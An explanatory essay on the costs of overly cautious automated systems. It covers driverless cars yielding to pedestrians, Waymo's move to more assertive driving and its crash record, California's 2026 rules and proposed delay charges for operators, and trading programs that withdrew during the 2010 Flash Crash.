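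On a busy street, the delay can become very long. If pedestrians step out at random at a rate of λ per second, and the car moves only when it has a clear gap of τ seconds, its average wait is

wait = (e^(λτ) − λτ − 1) / λ

If the car needs a 5-second gap, it waits on average 1.5 seconds when someone steps out every 10 seconds, 17 seconds when someone does so every 2 seconds, and 142 seconds when someone does so every second. If 300 vehicles an hour arrive behind the car and can't pass, about 12 are queueing by the end of the 142-second wait.

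### Millard-Ball's prediction about pedestrians

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used the game of chicken to predict how driverless cars would affect city streets. He explains in a summary for Planetizen, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, that pedestrians now usually give way even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the chance that the driver is drunk or inattentive is too high. A driverless car removes that risk. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, when he replaced the human driver in his model with a self-driving car, the pedestrian crossed first.

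He expects pedestrians to be able to act "with impunity", which might help cities become more pedestrian-oriented. But he also expects the cars to move slowly in urban traffic, and this strategic disadvantage might put people off using them, as UC Santa Cruz also reports.

The argument depends on pedestrians recognising a driverless car. According to the paper described in The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, people may wait to make sure a car has seen them as long as most cars still have human drivers. This caveat matters less for Waymo, because its cars carry the company's name and conspicuous sensors.

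Experiments give the prediction only limited support. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), participants pressed a button when they would start to cross in front of an automated car. When the car yielded, over 90% of those who crossed in front of it waited until it had stopped or nearly stopped. In 118 of 3,000 trials, participants pressed the button while the car was still far away and had not shown what it would do. When the car did not yield, a flashing AV icon slightly increased the share of people who crossed in front of it, as Millard-Ball's argument would suggest.

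People also differed in how they reacted to a car without a visible driver. In the virtual crossings of *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020), some participants took more risks, such as crossing without looking at the car. Others became more careful because they could not make eye contact with anyone, and one became more careful because of a crash early in the experiment.

Neither experiment fully tests the prediction, because some of the cars did not yield. A pedestrian who has seen even a few cars fail to stop should wait, according to the payoff table, so the participants' caution is compatible with Millard-Ball's model. But it also shows that pedestrians could easily lose their advantage if an operator made its cars yield a little less predictably.

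Reports from San Francisco support the part of the argument about other drivers. Katherine Bindley, who covered Waymo for the Wall Street Journal, said in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo used to "always let you go".

### The freezing robot problem

A cautious car can get stuck even if nobody tries to exploit it. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies robots that move through crowds. The robot's planner predicts where each person might walk and searches for a path that avoids all of them. Once the crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves.

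The problem arises when a planner predicts people's movements without accounting for how they will react to the robot. Suppose 20 people are nearby, and each has a 10% chance of walking across the robot's path in the next few seconds. If the planner treats them as independent, it calculates the chance of a clear path as 0.9²⁰, or 12%. That is too low for any reasonable safety limit, so the robot stays where it is.

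In reality, people step aside. If each person who would have crossed the robot's path makes room 99.9% of the time, the chance of a conflict with any one person falls from 10% to 0.01%, and the robot has a 99.8% chance of getting through without a conflict. Trautman, Ma and colleagues argue in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates this cooperation. Better sensors and forecasts don't remove the problem, because a dense crowd may leave no free path even if the robot knows exactly where everyone would otherwise go.

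A planner that predicts people will make room for the car is less likely to block the street, but it is also less safe around people who don't make room. Someone looking at a phone may not notice the car, and a small child may not understand it. The planner therefore needs to estimate whether each person has seen the car and will react.

### "Confidently assertive" cars in San Francisco

Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Waymo had deliberately changed its cars' driving style to try to make them "confidently assertive", in the words of Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company. He said that overly passive cars become disruptive, and that the change was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco".

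Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. Traffic law forbids crossing a double yellow line, but it also forbids obstructing traffic. A human driver would cross the line to get past, and Waymo's cars now do so too. Ludwick did not comment on specific reports of rule-breaking, but said the cars are designed to respect the rules of the road.

The other reports come from people who watched the cars or rode in them, and their reliability varies:

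| Reported behaviour | Who reported it | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal U-turn in San Bruno, September 2025 | A police sergeant who saw it | A remote operator apologised and promised to look into it |
| Rolling through a stop without coming to a halt | A resident repeating a friend's account | The cars are designed to stop fully |
| Accelerating as soon as a pedestrian had passed the front of the car | The pedestrian | None reported |
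| Going out of turn at a four-way stop, then changing lanes without signalling | Bindley's article | None reported |
| Two cars changing lanes in a tunnel at the same time | A driver behind them | None reported |

The U-turn is the best supported of these, because a police officer saw it and the operator did not dispute it. The rolling stop is the least supported. Nothing in the reports suggests that Waymo programmed its cars to roll through stop signs, as the carmaker in the earlier recall did. An illegal U-turn could also result from failing to read a sign, which a cautiously programmed car might do too. Police in California could not ticket a driverless car at the time. Rules that took effect on 1 July 2026 let them send the operator a notice of noncompliance, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

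### Who gains when a car stops yielding

One reading of the change is that Waymo removed a burden it had been placing on other people. The delivery truck example fits this reading well. If the truck unloads for five minutes and 300 vehicles an hour arrive behind a waiting Waymo, 25 drivers get stuck and lose about an hour in total. Crossing the line saves that time but puts some risk on oncoming drivers, which a car with a clear view can keep small by waiting for a gap.

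On the other reading, Waymo moved risk onto pedestrians and other drivers to win business. This reading fits the pedestrian's account better. Accelerating a second earlier saves a second for the passenger and perhaps for a few cars behind, but leaves less room if the pedestrian stumbles or turns back. The U-turn saved time for the car but didn't help anyone behind it.

At a four-way stop, more assertive driving mostly shifts waiting time from the Waymo's passenger to other drivers. When two cars arrive together, one has to wait, so if the Waymo goes first where it used to yield, its passenger gains the few seconds that the other driver loses. Traffic as a whole gains only if yielding used to keep both cars waiting, or if more cars were waiting behind the Waymo than behind the other car.

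Ludwick's remarks contain both motives, which don't conflict because a fleet that blocks streets annoys the city and loses customers. One frequent passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown because the cars weren't agile enough, and had once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car. She now takes them there without hesitation, although she sometimes thinks a manoeuvre was "really close". A close pass also affects nearby cyclists and drivers, who, unlike the passenger, didn't choose the ride.

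The first reading is more convincing for obstacles that would otherwise hold up traffic behind the car, and the second is more convincing for crosswalks and illegal turns. The crash record is needed to determine how much risk the whole change added, because a company's motives and a few anecdotes are not enough.

### Waymo's crash record through June 2026

Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the areas where it operates. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over that distance. Seven of its crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers.

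These figures make it unlikely that a Waymo is more dangerous to pedestrians than the average human driver. But choosing between the two readings of the 2025 change requires a comparison with Waymo's own earlier cars, which the figures don't provide because they combine every software version since the service began. Suppose half of the miles came before the change, with 0.60 injury crashes per million miles, and half came after it, with 0.74. The average would be the published 0.67, which is 82% below the human rate of 3.77, so a 23% rise in the injury crash rate could go unnoticed.

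Waymo's record on the most serious crashes improved slightly over the period. The company told Bindley in December 2025 that it had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers, and by June 2026 the figure was 95%. But the later figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected of human drivers. One more crash would have lowered it by almost two percentage points, so the improvement is weak evidence about how the change in driving style affected safety.

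An independent comparison also finds a low crash rate, though the advantage is smaller. In *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read individual crash reports and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers'. In San Francisco it was 35% lower.

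The two analyses use different human baselines. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues count 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues count police-reported crashes across a wider urban area. Waymo's method gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, and theirs gives 76%. Almost half the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept were also empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

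The IIHS data end in 2024, before Bindley reported the new style, so they provide a baseline. Repeating the study with 2026 data could show whether the crash rate changed. That would take a lot of work, because the researchers had to interpret hundreds of crash reports by hand. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the current data collection system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

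### Recalls and the California freeway ban

According to *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* in Roads & Bridges, Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, the month of Bindley's article, over how its cars behaved around stopped school buses. Stopping for a school bus, like stopping at a stop sign, mainly protects people outside the car. But the recall doesn't show whether the cars failed because Waymo had made them more assertive or because they misinterpreted the situation.

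The freeway incidents of 2026 raise the same question. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars weave slowly across the lanes to hold vehicles back. Similar construction-zone incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures.

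Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The company then paused freeway rides in all its markets, although the state's order covered only California. It was the second such halt of the year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

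Two recalls followed on 19 November, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that over 4,400 cars were recalled. At least eight incidents in closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, and a few days later the three cars entered the closure on Highway 101.

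None of these events by itself shows that assertive driving caused harm. Wilkins quotes an official description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which points to a problem with perception. Roads & Bridges, citing TechCrunch, reports that some cars in the earlier incidents entered construction lanes because the software prioritized avoiding other hazards, which means caution about one danger led them into another. Waymo launched its freeway service only in November 2025, so some of these incidents may have happened because the company was new to offering rides on freeways.

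The car at the traffic break looks most like a case of excessive assertiveness. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. A more timid Waymo might have done the same without understanding why. One advantage of a wide margin is that it also protects people in situations the designers did not foresee. But a single video can't show what an earlier version of the software would have done.

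### Are hesitant cars hit from behind more often?

More assertive driving could also make the road safer if hesitation causes rear-end crashes. A driver who expects the car ahead to go may hit it when it stops. In that case, Waymo's earlier caution would have put the people behind at risk of a crash as well as delaying them.

Rear-end crashes have featured prominently in automated-car crash records from early on. In Waymo's 2020 crash data, described in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, another vehicle struck the Waymo in 15 of the 16 actual or simulated rear-end crashes. In eight of the actual crashes, however, the Waymo had stopped or was slowing gradually for a traffic control or the traffic ahead, as any driver would. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) also finds that rear-end crashes were frequent in 322 California collision reports.

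Front-to-rear crashes can make up a large share of automated cars' crashes because the cars avoid most other kinds, even if other drivers don't hit them unusually often. In Waymo's figures through June 2026, front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the crashes with injuries, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. But Waymo had 48% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 96% fewer crashes between vehicles at intersections.

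*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares how often driverless cars hit other vehicles and get hit, using crashes from 2021 to 2024 that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. Human drivers rear-ended others as often as they were rear-ended. This ratio alone cannot show whether driverless cars get hit more often than human-driven cars or just rarely hit anyone else.

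Jang finds no sign that abrupt braking distorted the result, because driverless cars were stationary in 52% of the rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. But a car that brakes abruptly may get hit while it is still slowing down, which would lower the share of stationary cars, so this comparison doesn't rule out a distortion.

Rates per mile answer the question more directly. Teoh and colleagues looked at rear-end crashes between two vehicles from 2021 to 2024:

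| Role in the crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate (per million miles) | Human rate (per million miles) | Waymo rate divided by human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |

The best estimate is that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven cars, even in the years when Waymo's cars had a reputation for hesitating. With only 13 crashes, the data are also barely consistent with no difference.

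Waymo's larger data set suggests a smaller advantage. Waymo's cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 169. If human drivers were rear-ended in half of theirs, that would be about 85 crashes. If Waymo's cars were rear-ended as often as in the table, that would be about 76 crashes, only about 10% fewer. Results also vary by city. ScienceBlog reports that an earlier study of 56.7 million miles found a slight increase in rear-end strikes on Waymo's cars in Phoenix.

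The crash studies therefore give little support to the idea that hesitant cars get hit much more often than others. Hesitation could still cause some crashes without raising the total, if earlier and smoother braking prevents a similar number. Waymo's comparison also counts only crashes in which something touches its own car. It leaves out crashes in which a Waymo stops suddenly and the two cars behind it hit each other, or a driver swerves to avoid an assertive Waymo and hits a lamp post.

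Data on near misses would help separate the two effects. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes 2026 rules that add hard braking and immobilised vehicles to the events operators must report. If assertive cars get stuck less often without braking hard more often, the first reading of Waymo's change becomes more plausible. A rise in hard braking would be a warning sign even before crashes increased.

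## Making operators pay for the delay they cause

If a driverless car injures someone, its operator may face a lawsuit, lose its permit and get weeks of bad publicity. The operator usually pays nothing when the car holds up 30 drivers for a minute each, and none of those drivers loses enough to make a complaint worthwhile. Operators therefore have a reason to choose wide safety margins.

Smith and Wansley's *Regulating Robotaxis* describes the consequences of a single crash for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over, stopped, and then moved off again with her trapped underneath. California suspended Cruise's permit, Cruise paid a federal fine of $1.5 million, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024. Some of this was punishment for misleading regulators by not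 mentioning the dragging. By comparison, Waymo resumed most of its service the afternoon after its cars blocked streets in the San Francisco blackout.

Suppose an extra check at a junction costs an operator 50 cents in staff time and lost business, and reduces its expected crash costs by $1. The check also delays the drivers behind by a total of six minutes, which costs them $2 if an hour of their time is worth $20. The operator gains 50 cents by adding the check, but the operator and the drivers together lose $1.50. If the operator had to pay the $2, it would drop the check.

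### How liability affects the care that carmakers choose

Economists have modelled the crash side of this choice in detail. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) describes a game in which a lawmaker first decides how to divide the cost of a crash. A single manufacturer then chooses its automated cars' level of care, meaning the quality of their sensors, and human drivers respond by choosing their own, meaning how attentively they drive. In the model, more care costs more but makes crashes rarer and less severe.

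When an automated car and a human driver crash, the manufacturer pays this share of the loss:

share = (σ_A / c_A) / (σ_A / c_A + σ_H / c_H)

Here c_A and c_H are the care that the automated car and the human driver take, and σ_A and σ_H are the standards that the lawmaker sets for them. Only the ratio of the standards, k = σ_H/σ_A, affects how the loss is split. If the car takes twice as much care as the driver, the manufacturer pays a third of the loss when the law treats them equally (k = 1), 71% when k is 0.2, which is stricter on automated cars, and 9% when k is 5.

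Di and colleagues first keep k at 1 and raise the share of automated cars. The manufacturer buys better sensors until about 70% of cars are automated, because it pays for more crashes as its fleet grows, and then cuts back slightly. Human drivers do the reverse, and they take less care around automated cars than around each other, which economists call moral hazard. Crashes and total costs still fall as automated cars spread.

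If the lawmaker can choose k, the best rule is stricter on human drivers while automated cars are in the minority and stricter on automated cars once they are in the majority. The early leniency toward automated cars lets the manufacturer use cheaper sensors, which slightly raises the crash rate but lowers total costs. If automated cars have separate lanes, the manufacturer no longer pays for crashes with human drivers, so it buys worse sensors. When fewer than about 60% of cars are automated, the total crash rate is then higher than in shared lanes.

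In another version, Di and colleagues add bad publicity by letting demand for automated cars fall as their crash losses rise. When the public reacts four times as strongly to the same loss, the share of automated cars drops from 79% to 33%. Di and colleagues suggest that in the early years bad publicity may hurt a manufacturer more than the direct cost of its crashes.

They also write that most manufacturers program their cars very conservatively because they don't know how severely the law will punish a crash. They warn that "too conservative driving may jeopardize the overall traffic efficiency" once automated cars are common, and recommend gradually relaxing the weight on crash losses. Their simulation doesn't support this advice, because both crashes and total costs fell when the manufacturer gave crash losses more weight. The warning may still be right, but the model can't test it, because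 total costs include only crashes and the cost of care, not delay to other drivers. For example, the model can count a manufacturer's spending on better sensors as care, but that spending doesn't slow the cars behind.

Most of these results take the number of automated cars as given. *Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment* (Dawid, Di and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that buyers choose between automated and human-driven cars. One company sells the automated cars and sets their price and safety. The policymaker decides what share of the damage the company pays when one of its cars causes a crash. The owner is liable for the rest, though owners with little money or insurance won't pay all of it.

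If the company has to pay a larger share of the damage, it builds safer cars but also charges more for them, so fewer people buy one. Suppose human-driven cars crash twice as often as automated cars. If stricter liability makes automated cars 5% safer but cuts their share of traffic from 60% to 50%, crashes rise by about 5%. In the simulations by Dawid and colleagues, the company should pay nothing if safety is cheap to improve, because it will then build very safe cars anyway to attract buyers. If safety is expensive to improve, it should pay for all the damage its cars cause. A safer automated car also avoids some crashes that human drivers would otherwise cause, so part of the benefit goes to people who bought human-driven cars.

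*Safety, liability, and insurance markets in the age of automated driving* (Vignon and Bahrami, 2024) assumes that an automated car relies on smart roadside equipment from a different company. A single company that supplied both would consider the full costs of accidents when choosing how safe to make them. If the two companies don't coordinate, the carmaker considers only part of those costs. A suitable liability rule can correct this, but ordinary car insurance can reduce safety even while guaranteeing full cover for accidents.

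In these models, carmakers don't bear the full cost of accidents, so the models mostly explain why a carmaker might take too little care. Lowering liability for crashes could reduce delay by leading operators to narrow their margins. But crash liability doesn't vary with traffic, so lowering it would also shorten gaps on empty roads, where long gaps delay nobody. A separate charge for delay would fall to zero on an empty road and leave the incentive to avoid crashes intact.

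### California's 2026 rules

California has chosen duties and penalties over a charge. The rules its DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 include the 30-second limit for answering first responders, whose dispatchers had waited far longer during the blackout. They also let local emergency officials close an area to automated cars by sending operators an electronic message. Operators then have two minutes to direct their cars out, and may lose their permits if they don't. This resembles the fixed duties Koopman and Widen proposed, but a car stuck in traffic can't leave, however promptly its operator tells it to.

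No rule in the DMV's announcement charges operators for delay itself. Under a law that Smith and Wansley date to 2024, police have been able since 1 July to send operators notices of noncompliance for moving violations, but the announcement doesn't mention a fine. Police might send a notice if a car illegally blocks a junction, but a car that keeps a long, legal gap in rush hour commits no violation, however much it delays others.

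When public safety requires it, the DMV can also limit a fleet's size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather it drives. An operator that often blocks emergency vehicles could lose a lot of revenue this way. But each restriction is a single large penalty, so an operator that expects to avoid it has little reason to cut delay by another minute. The department's best-documented action since then, the November freeway ban on Waymo, was a response to danger, not delay.

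The new reports of immobilised vehicles could help a regulator work out a charge if they were combined with data on how long each car stood still and how many people were behind it. But the reports leave out cars that merely drive too cautiously.

### Charging all traffic or only robotaxis

The standard economic remedy for an external cost is a Pigouvian tax, which makes people pay for the harm they do to others. Smith and Wansley support the idea but warn that taxing only robotaxis would push passengers towards other cars, which also cause congestion. They would therefore prefer to charge all forms of travel. If that isn't feasible, their next choices are, in order, all motor vehicles, only vehicles in fleets, only automated vehicles and, as a last resort, robotaxis alone. A charge on a narrow group should also rise automatically with that group's share of travel.

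Governments may have to start near the bottom of this list for political reasons. About 92% of American households have a motor vehicle and might resist new charges on it, while robotaxis belong to a few companies that can handle complicated rules. Smith and Wansley think the opportunity to start with robotaxis will shrink as they become popular.

They are concerned about congestion from extra trips and from robotaxis driving without passengers, which Waymo's cars in San Francisco do more than 40% of the time. They favour charges for entering city centres, variable tolls on busy roads, and market prices for parking. New York introduced a city-centre charge in January 2025, and travel times on the bridges and tunnels into lower Manhattan fell. A charge like this reduces the number of cars, but it is the same whether a car keeps a large or small safety margin, so it gives operators no reason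 to change that margin.

San Francisco's tax on robotaxi and ride-hailing trips also doesn't vary with the delay a car causes. For a ride in an electric car, the operator owes 1.5% of the fare, or 30 cents on a $20 trip, whether the car kept up with traffic or blocked a junction for ten minutes. Smith and Wansley criticise the tax for leaving out private cars, because this tilts the market in favour of private cars.

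Smith and Wansley credit Brad Templeton with a proposal that comes closer to a charge for delay. He suggested a fee for each square foot of road a vehicle uses, for every second it uses it. A stationary car would be charged for as long as it stood in the road, and if the fee counted the empty space in front of a car, a longer gap would cost more. Smith and Wansley doubt that voters would accept this, because Americans dislike devices that report their movements to the government. That objection is weaker for robotaxis, whose operators already have to give the state detailed data on every trip.

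### How large a charge would be

The earlier example of cruise control on a busy road shows roughly how much such a charge might be. In that example, 400 of the 2,000 cars in a busy hour kept the longest gap, and drivers lost 22 vehicle-hours. At $20 per vehicle-hour, the loss is $440, or an average of $1.10 for each of those 400 cars.

A flat charge of $1.10 would be wrong for most of those cars, because the delay each one adds depends on when it passes:

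| When the cautious car passes | Delay its extra gap adds for others | Charge at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| At night, with no queue | None | $0 |
| At the start of the busy hour | 14 minutes | $4.70 |
| Halfway through the busy hour | 7 minutes | $2.30 |

If each of the 400 cars paid for the delay it added, the charges would come to about $930, roughly twice what drivers lost. The charges exceed the loss because the lane has room for some long gaps before a queue forms, so removing one cautious car saves more than the average delay per cautious car. The charge has to match that saving to give the car's driver the right incentive. The government could return the money to households, as Smith and Wansley suggest for similar taxes.

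The same arithmetic supports their preference for charging everyone. An ordinary driver who joins the lane at the start of the busy hour also delays each of the 2,000 cars behind by about 1.76 seconds, which adds up to 59 minutes, or $19.50. The cautious car costs others about $24.20 in total, so a charge on its extra gap alone would cover only a fifth of the delay it causes and none of the delay that ordinary drivers cause.

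For a robotaxi that blocks a lane, the calculation is simpler. If q vehicles an hour arrive behind it and can't get past for t hours, they lose a total of

delay = q × t² / 2

In the earlier example of a 12-minute wait with 300 vehicles an hour, drivers lost six hours, so the charge would be $120. A two-minute wait would cost only $3.30, because fewer drivers get stuck and each waits less time. On a street with ten vehicles an hour, a 12-minute wait would cost $4. An operator facing these charges would have a strong reason to answer its cars quickly, and to hire extra staff if long waits were common enough.

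The formula slightly understates the delay, because the queue takes time to clear after the robotaxi moves. It also shouldn't apply to delays to ambulances, since $20 an hour is a poor measure of what a patient loses by waiting. A firm duty to get out of the way, like California's two-minute rule, suits emergencies better than a price.

### Would the charge penalise safety?

An operator that pays for the delay it causes still has a reason to be careful if it also pays for crashes. If a car stops because its sensors may have detected a child, its operator might have to pay for the queue behind it, but stopping could also spare the operator the cost of a crash. Suppose a long gap at the start of the busy hour prevents $6 of expected crash costs and causes $4.70 of delay. The operator would keep the gap and pay for the delay. If the gap prevented only $3 of expected crash costs, the operator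 would shorten it, and the time saved would be worth more than the added risk.

The argument fails if the operator doesn't bear the full cost of crashes. If it paid for only half of the $6, it would give up a gap worth keeping, because the $4.70 charge would exceed its $3 benefit. This is a serious problem for private cars. South Carolina requires only $25,000 of insurance for a single injury, according to Smith and Wansley, while California makes automated-car companies show that they can pay a $5 million judgment. A delay charge is therefore less risky for robotaxi fleets than for private cars on cruise control. It would also work badly alongside zero company liability, the policy Dawid and colleagues find best when safety is cheap, because a company that paid for delay but not for crashes would be tempted to cut its margins too far.

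Operators can also reduce delay without giving up protection. A robotaxi can pull over before it asks for help, or avoid a narrow street at rush hour. A charge based on the delay rewards these changes, while a charge on the number of checks or the length of the gap would reward operators only for shrinking the margin. Some margins should have a legal minimum however much delay they cause, such as a full stop for a school bus, because children can't negotiate with the operator and a payment after a crash doesn't undo an injury.

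Even with full liability, an operator might cut its safety margins too much. A delay bill arrives every month, but serious crashes are rare, so a manager under pressure to save money may notice only the bill. A regulator could start with a low charge and watch the crash rate, but this would be slow. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet that drives 5 million miles a month has three or four such crashes a month, so a 20% increase could take years to detect.

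The charge also has to allow for margins that help other drivers, such as a gap that absorbs a stop-and-go wave. A fee based on the gap's length would discourage such gaps, but with a fee based on delay, the owner would pay nothing for a gap that delayed nobody.

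## Trading programs that withdrew in the 2010 Flash Crash

A firm that trades by computer usually gives its program a risk limit, which caps the program's position, losses or order size. When one program reaches its limit and stops buying, another can normally take the next trade. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large investor sold faster than the usual buyers would buy, and US share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

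### Order books and inventory caps

Most electronic markets match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks). Someone who wants to sell immediately sells at the highest bid. Once that bid is used up, the next sale happens at the next-highest bid, so a market is liquid only if enough bids and asks are waiting.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Its price moves in ticks of a quarter of an index point, each worth $12.50 per contract. According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), about 500 contracts typically waited at the best price on each side of the order book. If every lower price also had bids for 500, a sale of 1,500 contracts would use up three price levels, and the last contract would sell two ticks below the first. If each level had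 bids for only 50, the same sale would use up 30 levels, and the last contract would sell 7.25 index points below the first.

Market makers supply many of these orders. They post bids and asks together and earn the difference when both trade. High-frequency traders do much the same at very high speed and hold each position briefly.

A trader who buys a contract and resells it one tick higher earns $12.50. If the index stands at 1,090 and falls by 1% before the resale, the trader loses $545, the profit from about 44 successful trades. A market-making program therefore caps its inventory, the contracts it has bought and not yet resold. It can lower its bids as the inventory grows, and at the cap it stops buying or starts to sell.

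The cap protects the firm but limits how much sudden selling the market can absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues describe a model by Huang and Wang in which market makers keep too little capacity for a large, temporary rush of sales because staying ready to trade is expensive. Waymo had a similar reason to employ too few remote staff for a blackout.

### The afternoon of 6 May

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash. They released their joint findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

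At 2:32 pm New York time, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". According to the joint findings, the company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts on an earlier occasion in the previous 12 months.

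| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 to 2:41 pm | High-frequency traders buy and build up a combined inventory of about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | They sell about 2,000 contracts, and the E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts, many with each other, but add only about 200 to their inventory |
| 2:45:28 | Bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading |
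| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon starts to rise |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The rapid reselling may also have sped up the fund's program. If traders pass the same 1,000 contracts around ten times in a minute, they add 10,000 to the volume without taking on any more of the fund's contracts. A program that aims for 9% of volume then sells 900 more in the next minute. The 9% rule was itself a kind of safety margin, meant to keep the fund from overwhelming the market, but it used volume to measure how much buyers could absorb.

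The fund sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or some 2,700 a minute, leaving 40,000 to sell. FOW reports that the regulators identified a firm that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51. If this was the fund, it sold the rest at about 6,700 a minute, while the price was recovering. Fast selling alone was therefore not enough to make the price collapse, and the number of buyers willing to trade also mattered.

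### Pauses in the stock market

The fall spread from futures to shares through arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price gaps between markets. They bought the cheaper E-mini futures and sold shares or funds that track the S&P 500.

Many stock market makers used trading programs that paused automatically after a large price move, giving staff time to check for faulty data and review the firm's losses. Some firms soon returned with lower bids or smaller orders, but others left the market altogether, according to the joint findings. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together the pauses removed bids that other people were relying on.

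The remaining bids included stub quotes, placeholder bids as low as a cent that market makers posted to meet an obligation to quote a price. Many of the sell orders that reached them were ordinary investors' stop-loss orders, instructions to a broker to sell once a price falls below a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices.

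The exchanges later cancelled those trades but let trades with smaller losses stand. An investor whose $10,000 of shares sold at half price lost $5,000. The buyer gained that amount if they held the shares until the price recovered. Much of the cost was therefore a transfer from people who had to sell to people who were able to buy.

### How the fastest traders behaved

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every regular E-mini trade during US stock-market hours from 3 to 6 May 2010, using data that identified the buyer's and seller's accounts. They classified more than 15,000 accounts by trading behaviour. To count as an intermediary, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the first three days. Its end-of-day position had to average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its position during the day could vary only slightly from its end-of-day level. The test used only data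 from 3 to 5 May, so an account that behaved differently in the crash on 6 May stayed in the group.

The 16 most active intermediaries were classed as high-frequency traders and the others as market makers:

| | High-frequency traders | Market makers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of active accounts, 3–5 May | 15 | 189 |
| Share of trading volume, 3–5 May | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Share of trading volume, 6 May | 28.6% | 9.0% |
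| Largest combined inventory, in contracts | about 4,000 | no more than 1,500 |

Both groups' shares of trading volume fell on 6 May, but total volume more than doubled, so both traded more contracts than usual. They also bought as the price fell. But their inventories never exceeded those of the previous days and were tiny compared with the fund's order.

As prices fell, investors building up or reducing longer-term positions sold, as a group, 33,944 more contracts than they bought, close to the 35,000 that the fund sold in the same period. If everyone else had behaved the same without the fund's program, longer-term buying and selling would have almost balanced. Other traders, probably including many arbitrageurs, bought most of the excess.

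The researchers compared intermediaries' inventories with prices second by second to see whether the intermediaries had changed their behaviour. High-frequency traders followed almost the same pattern during the fall as at other times, while the market makers' pattern changed. This is evidence against the theory that high-frequency traders started the crash by suddenly changing how they traded.

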